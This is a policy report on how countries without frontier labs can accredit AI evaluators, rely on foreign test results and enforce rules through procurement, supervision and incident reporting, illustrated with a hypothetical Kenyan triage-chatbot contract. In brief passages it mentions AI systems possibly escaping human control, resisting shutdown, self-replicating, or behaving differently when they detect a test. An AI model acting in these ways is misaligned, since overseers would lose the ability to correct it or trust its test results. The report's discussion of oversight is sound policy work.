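Singapore has concentrated on bringing suppliers and testers together. In a 2025 pilot, its regulator and the AI Verify Foundation matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms. Participants found that they had to work out the risks of each application and that suitable test data rarely existed already. The pilot did not certify anyone, but it gave the testing firms practice and the regulator examples of useful tests. Singapore then turned the pilot into a permanent sandbox.

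A country with no AI testing firms could copy this cheaply. Kenya's capital markets regulator has already run a sandbox for financial products. A health sandbox would need clinicians, a few testers and a supplier willing to disclose its product's faults to the authority that might later penalise it for them.

### Accrediting laboratories and certifiers

If a commissioner relies on an outside laboratory, someone must check whether the laboratory is competent. National accreditation bodies do this in other fields, using international standards for each kind of checker.

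| Standard | Who has to meet it | What accreditation would show in the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | The laboratory can run the urgent-message test competently and get consistent results |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products | The certifier can decide impartially whether the chatbot meets a fixed requirement |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | The auditor is competent to judge how the supplier manages AI |
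| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisers of proficiency tests | The organiser can fairly compare laboratories that test the same thing |

In a proficiency test, several laboratories examine the same item and the organiser compares their results. The mathematics test in the International Network's 2024 pilot worked much like this. An accreditation body could require laboratories to repeat such comparisons every year. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding some of the comparisons among ordinary jobs, as forensic laboratories do, to see whether staff work as carefully when they do not know they are being tested.

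A competent laboratory can still run a test that measures the wrong thing, so it would have to show separately that missed messages in the test predict missed patients in the clinic. Drug regulators ask for similar proof when a company proposes a new way of analysing a medicine.

Auditors of management systems have had a standard, ISO/IEC 42006, since 2025. Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators yet exist, which is too broad a claim for these auditors but fits evaluators who test models. ISO/IEC's series on testing AI and its guide to designing certification schemes for AI systems were both unfinished in July 2026. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed that an EU taskforce write standards for evaluating general-purpose models, approve outside evaluators and recheck them periodically.

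Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She would rather developers published their evidence so that others could argue about it. Her objection is persuasive for that risk but much weaker for a triage chatbot, since doctors already agree fairly well on which patients are urgent. Accreditors could start with narrow tests, such as whether a chatbot correctly identifies urgent patients, and add others as methods improve.

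The British government has also been cautious. In its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, it estimated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 and set up an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. But it judged accrediting whole firms premature and planned to begin with professional standards for individuals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri go further, suggesting that the AI Security Institute help define the requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS, the accreditation body, approve those that qualify. Public bodies would then have a list of suppliers to choose from. Kenya's accreditation body, KENAS, could eventually approve firms in the same way.

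### The evaluators' own standard

With no official scheme available, evaluators wrote their own rules. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power and time, and the freedom to choose their methods and present their results.

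The AEF-1 standard has gained some influence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites it as an example and lists three early adopters. One is METR, whose staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). Adopters fill in a checklist about their own evaluation, so AEF-1 is itself a form of self-assessment.

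Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in the checklist's rules on conflicts of interest. The relevant question covers only evaluators who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, not people who have just left the company or hope to join it. In a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks about a job there. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months.

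AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

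Bak-Coleman does not show that any of these ties changed a finding. Evaluators are also scarce, so excluding everyone with a past link to a developer might leave very few people who can do the work. But most of the gaps would be easy to close. A country that wrote AEF-1 into a contract could add questions about past jobs, job offers and competitors, with a time limit of, say, four years.

An evaluator that hopes to be invited back would still be under pressure even with a longer checklist. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also points to shared funders and board members among the Forum's organisations, many of which grew with money from the effective altruism movement. Foreign officials may care more about whether any of the evaluators answers to them than about these ties.

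### When the developer pays

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for this work. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a business partnership with Anthropic to help clients adopt its models. This partnership is hard to reconcile with the Forum's letter, which calls for evaluators that have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

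Control over publication has been another difficulty. Reuters reports in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that both developers sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, after their leaders had promised editorial independence, because the developers feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

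In other industries, companies normally pay their own inspectors. Under Europe's lift law, the installer chooses the notified body, but that body can lose its official status for poor work. When control of credit rating agencies was weak before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and risky mortgage securities ended up with excellent ratings.

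Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a fund, with an administrator assigning an approved evaluator to each job so that developers can't choose their own. Drug companies have paid similar fees for reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also proposes a common fund, but a voluntary one started by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. Voluntary funding would arrive sooner, though developers could more easily influence it or cut it off. Kalkar and colleagues belong to organisations that evaluate AI and might gain from compulsory fees, but Anthropic, which would have to pay the fees, has also endorsed pooled funding.

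Evaluators need enough time as well as money. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers demand results very quickly. Suppose clinicians can mark 40 of the chatbot's answers a day and find that 6% are failures. After five working days they have marked 200 answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 2.7% to 9.3%. After twenty days they have marked 800, and the interval narrows to about 4.4% to 7.6%. The shorter test also leaves no time to investigate a surprising answer.

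Evaluators should therefore be able to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want rules to recognise this as a valid outcome, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding information. A regulator could go further and treat such a finding as a failure to prove compliance.

### Accepting results from abroad

Few countries could afford to repeat every test. Three existing government arrangements show how a small country can use foreign test results and still make the final decision itself.

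| Field | What a country can accept | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory testing | Results from a laboratory that a recognised foreign body has accredited | Which limit applies and whether the product may be sold |
| IT security | A foreign certificate for a particular version of a product | Whether that level of security is enough for the intended use |
| Medicines | Another regulator's assessment, as a major part of its own review | Whether to approve the medicine, and on what conditions |

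Accreditation bodies for laboratory testing inspect one another. Under an arrangement dating from 2000, those that pass treat laboratories accredited by the others as equivalent to those they accredit themselves. If the Kenyan and British accreditation bodies, KENAS and UKAS, both took part for AI testing, a Kenyan official could trust, without visiting, that an accredited British laboratory worked competently. Accreditation would not show whether the laboratory had used the right test messages.

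In IT security, members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards. Some members only use certificates and don't issue them, so a country without testing laboratories can join and benefit immediately. The arrangement mostly covers the lower levels of scrutiny, because governments are reluctant to trust foreigners with their most sensitive systems. Countries would probably be just as reluctant to rely on one another's tests of AI for military or intelligence use.

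Medicines regulators use a practice called reliance, in which one regulator gives great weight to another's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. It first checks that the product is the same one the other regulator assessed. The World Health Organization publishes a list of authorities that meet its standards, so smaller regulators know whose work to trust. No such list exists for AI, and membership of the International Network is no substitute because the Network does not rate its members' competence.

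Reliance seems the most suitable model for AI because it does not require Kenya to accept a result that fits its patients badly. It would also let Kenya save its effort for questions that no other country will ask.

### Updates, languages and confidential reports

A developer may change a chatbot several times within a year, whereas the composition of a medicine tablet should stay the same. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators review their findings whenever a new version of a language model goes into use.

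In IT security certification, the manufacturer describes what an update changed, and the certifier either extends the certificate or requires a new evaluation. This works when engineers can point to the lines of code they altered. A retrained language model may give different answers on subjects the developer never meant to touch, so a description of the change is not enough. The ministry would have to put its 400 messages to the new version and compare the results message by message, as in the robustness test. With a private test set and an automated judge that clinicians have already checked, it could do this after every update. The supplier must also be obliged to announce updates, or the ministry will not know when to test.

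Language also limits how far one country can rely on another's test results. A British finding that a model cannot help someone build a weapon is useful in Nairobi, though a tester may have to check that the model also refuses such requests in Kiswahili. British findings on medical advice in English are much less useful there. Kalkar and colleagues hold that no result should automatically be applied to another country, group of users or way of working.

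A foreign laboratory with better computers could run tests that Kenyan clinicians write and score. Kenya would need the full logs and the right to publish. There is a precedent in medicines regulation, where the European Medicines Agency can assess a medicine intended for countries outside the EU, together with the World Health Organization and experts from the countries concerned.

Getting the report will often be the hardest part. The scheme that Kalkar and colleagues propose does not include foreign regulators among the recipients. It gives the full findings to the company and the oversight body, the findings about a buyer's own system to that buyer, and a short statement of scope, result and limitations to the public.

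More independent audit reports should be available before long. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risks. California will recognise qualified evaluators but will not require anyone to hire them. Kenya could ask for the Illinois audit reports when a ministry buys a product built on one of the audited models. Even a complete audit would cover only catastrophic risks, so a ministry buying a health chatbot would still have to find out for itself whether the chatbot recognises when a child needs a doctor.

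## Ways to enforce without a frontier lab

A ministry that finds a fault in a foreign model has to decide whom it can compel to act. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that it should not try to compel the developer. In Leicht's account, Europe's privacy law succeeded abroad because mid-level officials worked it out quietly and companies had built their compliance systems before anyone powerful objected. AI gets far more attention. The American government watches closely who regulates its technology companies, and a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask Washington for help. Confronting the developer also uses up bargaining power that the country may need elsewhere, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

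Leicht knows of only one detailed plan for coercion, from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI. It involves threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure, which Leicht considers politically impossible. In September 2026, Britain's institute lost early access to new models at the White House's request, which also suggests that Leicht is right about the balance of power.

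The evidence from Europe is more mixed. Leicht calls the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice "a very effective implementation tool" and mainly doubts that the Commission could enforce it once it became costly for a developer. But The EU AI Act Newsletter points out that American companies already cooperate with European enforcement of rules on moving data and connecting services.

Even successful European enforcement might do little for Kenya. Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two, a pattern called the Brussels effect. According to *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, this happens only if a company cannot easily make a separate product line for Europe. Christoph thinks AI companies can easily do so by limiting the extra paperwork to Europe, but Iradukunda thinks the Code's measures change the model itself.

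The two are closer than they seem, because Schwab and colleagues report that Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, whose developers may eventually have to change the model to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may shape what the world expects of these developers. If so, Kenya would get safer models at no cost but have no say in which faults the developers fixed.

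Leicht wants countries in this position to build defences against misuse, protect their economies and use AI well. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that these countries can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht has also proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, according to a podcast summary by Tom Reed. Kenya could not afford this alone.

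Governments can still enforce rules against the people who sell and use AI in their countries, without waiting for a treaty. Schwab and colleagues find that some existing laws lack only one element. For example, the Dubai International Financial Centre restricted autonomous systems in 2023, and needed only to add a certification framework in 2026 to make the restriction possible to check. A rule on deployment in a market as small as Kenya's is unlikely to alarm the US government, but it is also unlikely to change how an American company trains its models.

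Such a country has four main levers:

| Lever | Who must comply | What triggers it | What can follow a failure | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public purchasing | Agencies and the firms that sell to them | A purchase or a major update | Loss of the sale or contract | Japan's check sheets |
| Sector supervision | Licensed firms, such as banks | Adoption of AI; routine supervision | Pressure from the supervisor; at worst, loss of the licence | The UAE central bank's guidance |
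| Market access | Whoever offers the product in the country | A breach of the law | A fine, suspension or ban | Italy's order against ChatGPT |
| Incident reporting | Developers, suppliers or users | Serious harm | A fine or corrective order, but often nothing | Brazil's rule for its courts |

### Public purchasing

A government can refuse to buy an AI system without passing an AI law. Japan has a procedure for this. On 12 June 2026 officials approved version 2.0 of *The Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026), which the Digital Agency publishes. It took effect on 1 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines for procurement and utilisation of generative AI* (2026). The documents for the *23rd Meeting for the Promotion of a Digital Society Executive Meeting* (2026) include a sheet for identifying high-risk projects and separate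 check sheets for the purchase and the contract.

Officials first assess a project's risk. The OECD lists the criteria from the guideline's first version, which include who will use the system, for what work, whether it involves personal or confidential data, and how staff will judge its output. Each ministry has a chief AI officer, and the Digital Agency runs an advice desk for those buying AI. Schwab and colleagues report that the check sheets require testing, with verification before release and after a major model update.

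A company that sells only to private hospitals can ignore the guideline, but other buyers could use its questions. Ryuta Hamamoto (2026), of the Japanese company TIMEWELL, found that most of the 64-page Japanese text concerns what a buyer should check with the seller. Hamamoto writes that almost all of this would suit a private company too.

In New South Wales, a government circular makes agencies responsible for assessing the AI systems they use. The mandatory assessment covers resistance to shutdown, limits on self-replication, and real-time kill switches. An agency that cannot get answers from the developer can only decline to use the system or accept the uncertainty.

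The best evidence that either scheme works would be a case where an agency rejected or withdrew a system because of its answers. By early December 2026, Japan's revised guideline had been in force for only three months, too short a time to judge it.

Governments can also use purchasing as industrial policy. Schwab and colleagues cite Leicht's distinction, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, between demanding the same evidence from every supplier and favouring domestic ones. Leicht regards favouring domestic suppliers as a first step towards harmful protectionism. A Brookings essay is more favourable to the idea and proposes binding, reciprocal procurement among economies such as Europe, Japan and South Korea, so that their AI companies have reliable customers. This might reduce dependence on American and Chinese models, but domestic models can also miss urgent cases.

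A development bank or charity that pays for a system can set its own conditions. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that no major funder of important AI systems in the Global South makes independent evaluation a condition of its money. The Inter-American Development Bank did commission an audit of Robot Laura, software that predicts which hospital patients in Brazil are likely to deteriorate. By 2021 the software had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. The auditors, from Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, found gaps in data protection and in how the predictions fitted into hospitals' decisions. A funder that required such an audit before paying the last instalment would have more influence over the supplier than one that asked for it afterwards.

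### Supervision of banks and other licensed firms

A financial supervisor already knows which firms it oversees and meets them regularly. In February 2026, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates announced guidance on AI for the institutions it licenses (CBUAE 2026). Banks remain responsible for AI they buy from vendors and may not use it for manipulative selling, according to Gulf News' *8 ways new AI rules will change how you bank*. Schwab and colleagues add that qualified outsiders must review these vendors' cybersecurity every year.

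The law firm Hadef & Partners (2026) says the guidance is not legally binding but shows what the supervisor will expect. Schwab and colleagues report, based on an expert review, that a bank that ignores it in practice risks its licence. The bank therefore has a reason to demand evidence from its vendor, and the vendor has a reason to ask the developer for it. A large bank will have more success with such requests than a small one.

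Indian banks will have much more reason to follow FREE-AI, an Indian committee's recommendations on AI in finance, once the Reserve Bank of India adopts them as its own instructions.

Sector supervision has already changed how companies deploy AI in Chile. The country's consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, and industry at first resisted. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. This change cost companies little, however, and they might resist much longer if they had to replace a model.

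A supervisor also has power only over its own sector. In Kenya, whichever authority licenses clinics could require them to use only tested chatbots, but it could not stop patients from asking a general chatbot at home. Older reporting rules can also fail to cover AI failures. A bank that must report suspicious payments, data breaches and service outages may not have to report that its chatbot gave thousands of customers bad advice.

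### Orders to stop

The EU can fine developers and order a model off its market. A smaller country can at least order a local seller to stop selling a model, and may be able to act against a foreign company that wants to keep its users in that country.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. About four weeks later, OpenAI restored the service with more information about its use of personal data, a way for users to object to training on their data, and an age check. These changes affected the service but not the model's abilities. Because Italy was applying European privacy law, OpenAI also had to consider the rest of the EU.

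Courts can act too. A constitutional challenge by two civil society groups, ODIA and CELS, brought the facial recognition searches in Buenos Aires to light. Galdon Clavell and Magaard record that a court then ruled the system unconstitutional. The court had an easier task than a regulator facing a frontier lab because the city ran the system and the court could order a technical examination of it.

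Both cases relied on general law that predated the AI system. A country without an AI act may therefore already have some powers to stop a deployment, although in both cases people had used the system for months before anyone intervened.

### Reports of serious incidents

Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four elements: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. If any is missing, nobody can enforce the duty in practice. Their survey found 27 reporting provisions, 19 of which state no consequence.

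| Rule | Addressee | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities, or the AI Office for some companies | A serious incident | Depends on severity | Fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The AI Office | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
| Brazil's rule for its courts | Another public body | An adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective orders |
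| South Korea's financial guidelines | The financial supervisor | An AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk | "Immediately" | None |

Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to report serious AI incidents. Brazil's rule has all four elements, but it covers only the judiciary, so it only makes one part of the state report to another.

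India has deliberately left out penalties. Its AI guidelines propose a national incident database that companies can report to without fear of punishment, and the FREE-AI committee favours a "tolerant, good-faith approach". This should encourage firms to admit mistakes. A government can keep most of that benefit if it penalises suppliers for hiding faults but not for reporting them on time.

Someone also needs to compare reports from different companies. Suppose three companies in Kenya sell health products built on the same model, and each product mishandles the same symptom twice in a month. Each company would see a small fault in its own product, and only someone who read all three reports would suspect the model. Schwab and colleagues found no rule that gives any body this job. The reporting channel promised in Kenya's national strategy does not yet exist, so the government could still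 design it so that staff compare reports across products.

Kenya might also rely on a foreign regulator for enforcement. Iradukunda suggests that a country keep a database sorted by the harm categories in the EU's Code and share it with the AI Office, which has the powers over developers that Kenya lacks. The Office would not have to act on Kenyan reports, and Iradukunda warns that the richer partner in such an arrangement tends to set the agenda.

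### A ministry buys a triage assistant

A hypothetical purchase by Kenya's health ministry shows how the seven steps from a principle to an enforceable check could become contract terms. All the figures in the example are invented. The ministry wants to buy a Kiswahili triage assistant that a Nairobi supplier has built on a closed American model. Patients text their symptoms, and the assistant tells them whether they should see a health worker that day or can wait. The ministry expects 10,000 messages a month, about 1,000 of them urgent. It has no contract with the American developer, so it can enforce only what is in its contract with the supplier.

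1. Requirement. The assistant may miss at most 5% of urgent cases and may send at most 20% of non-urgent patients to a clinic. Without the second limit, the supplier could pass by having the assistant tell everyone to come in that day. At the 20% limit, the assistant would already cause 1,800 unnecessary visits a month.
2. Responsible party. The supplier answers for the whole product, including the model. It must obtain from the developer a fixed model version, notice before that version is withdrawn, and permission for outside testing. A supplier that cannot obtain these has to say so in its bid, and the ministry may then prefer a rival that uses an open-weight model.
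3. Test access. The ministry's testers may send messages to an exact copy of the product at any time, without warning the supplier. They receive complete logs. Neither the supplier nor the developer may keep the test messages or train on them.
4. Local test items. Kenyan clinicians write 1,600 urgent and 1,600 non-urgent messages in the language patients use, with spelling mistakes and English words mixed in. The ministry keeps them secret and regularly replaces some of them.
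5. Independent scorer. The ministry chooses and pays a laboratory that does no other business with the supplier or developer. The assistant must record "today" or "can wait" with each reply, so ordinary software can count the errors without an automated judge. Clinicians read a sample to make sure that the advice patients see matches the recorded category.
6. Disclosure. The laboratory sends its full results to the ministry and the health regulator at the same time. The supplier must notify a named official within 24 hours if a patient dies or needs emergency care after the assistant advised waiting, and within 72 hours of any other serious fault. It loses part of its fee if it reports late.
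7. Consequence. If the assistant fails a test, or if an incident suggests immediate danger, the ministry may suspend it and stop paying. The supplier has 30 days to repair the fault, after which the ministry may cancel the contract.

The incident terms have to distinguish a serious event from an ordinary error. An assistant that just met the 5% limit would still miss 50 urgent cases a month. If the supplier had to send an emergency notice for each one, officials might soon stop reading the notices. The clinics should report the total number of ordinary misses each month.

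The contract also has to specify the pass mark as a number of errors. If the supplier has to prove that the true miss rate is below 5%, the limit of 13 misses in 400 urgent messages becomes 64 in 1,600, or 4%. The supplier's chance of passing depends on both the quality of the assistant and the size of the test:

| True miss rate | Chance of passing with 400 messages | Chance of passing with 1,600 messages |
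|---|---|---|
| 3% | 68% | 99% |
| 4% | 27% | 53% |
| 5% | 6% | 3.5% |

A small test can therefore fail a good supplier. An assistant that misses only 3% of urgent cases would fail a 400-message test almost a third of the time, but would almost never fail one with 1,600 messages. The supplier should be willing to share the cost of the larger test, as long as the ministry still chooses the laboratory and controls the messages.

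Suppose the first version misses 58 of the 1,600 urgent messages, within the 64 allowed, and passes. Seven months later the developer withdraws the model, and the supplier moves to its successor. The contract requires a new test before patients use the new version. The new version misses 83 messages, or 5.2%, so it stays out of service.

The supplier will want to try again, and with unlimited retests it might eventually pass by luck. An assistant with a true miss rate of exactly 5% has a 3.5% chance of passing a single test, but about a 16% chance of passing at least one of five tests on fresh messages. The contract therefore allows one retest within the 30 days, on messages that neither company has seen, and only after the supplier has explained what it changed.

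The right to suspend the assistant is useful only if patients can get help another way. The ministry would have to keep enough nurses on a telephone line to take over urgent messages, and test the handover before a suspension. The same arrangement would help if the developer went out of business or the American government cut off foreign access, which the Nairobi supplier could not prevent. The contract does not cover private clinics that buy the same assistant, but the health regulator could require it to pass the ministry's test before they use it.

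### Risks that developers fix in training

The supplier can rewrite the assistant's instructions, add medical documents or put a filter in front of it, but cannot retrain a closed model. If the model learned too little about how Kenyans describe a sick child, these repairs may not be enough. If they aren't, the ministry will have to choose another product.

The contract does not control what the same model can do elsewhere. A triage test does not measure whether the model would help someone hack a hospital or make a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. If the ministry cancels the contract, the clinics lose the assistant, but anyone with an internet connection can still use the model. A supervisor or a court in Nairobi would have the same problem, because the company that could remove the model's harmful abilities is in another country.

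Countries might gain some influence by acting together. The Australian Institute of International Affairs concludes in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that middle powers cannot enforce a pause in AI development but can bring others together and draft standards. Schwab and colleagues cite a similar argument that developers' incentives change when several sizeable economies set the same requirements for the systems they buy. If health ministries across East Africa used the same Kiswahili test, a developer might train its next model on more Kiswahili to win their business.

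It would have no such reason to remove the model's ability to find flaws in hospital software, because other customers pay for that ability. Kenya would have to prepare for misuse of such an ability, as Leicht advises, by repairing and monitoring its own hospital networks before an attacker with a better model finds the flaws.
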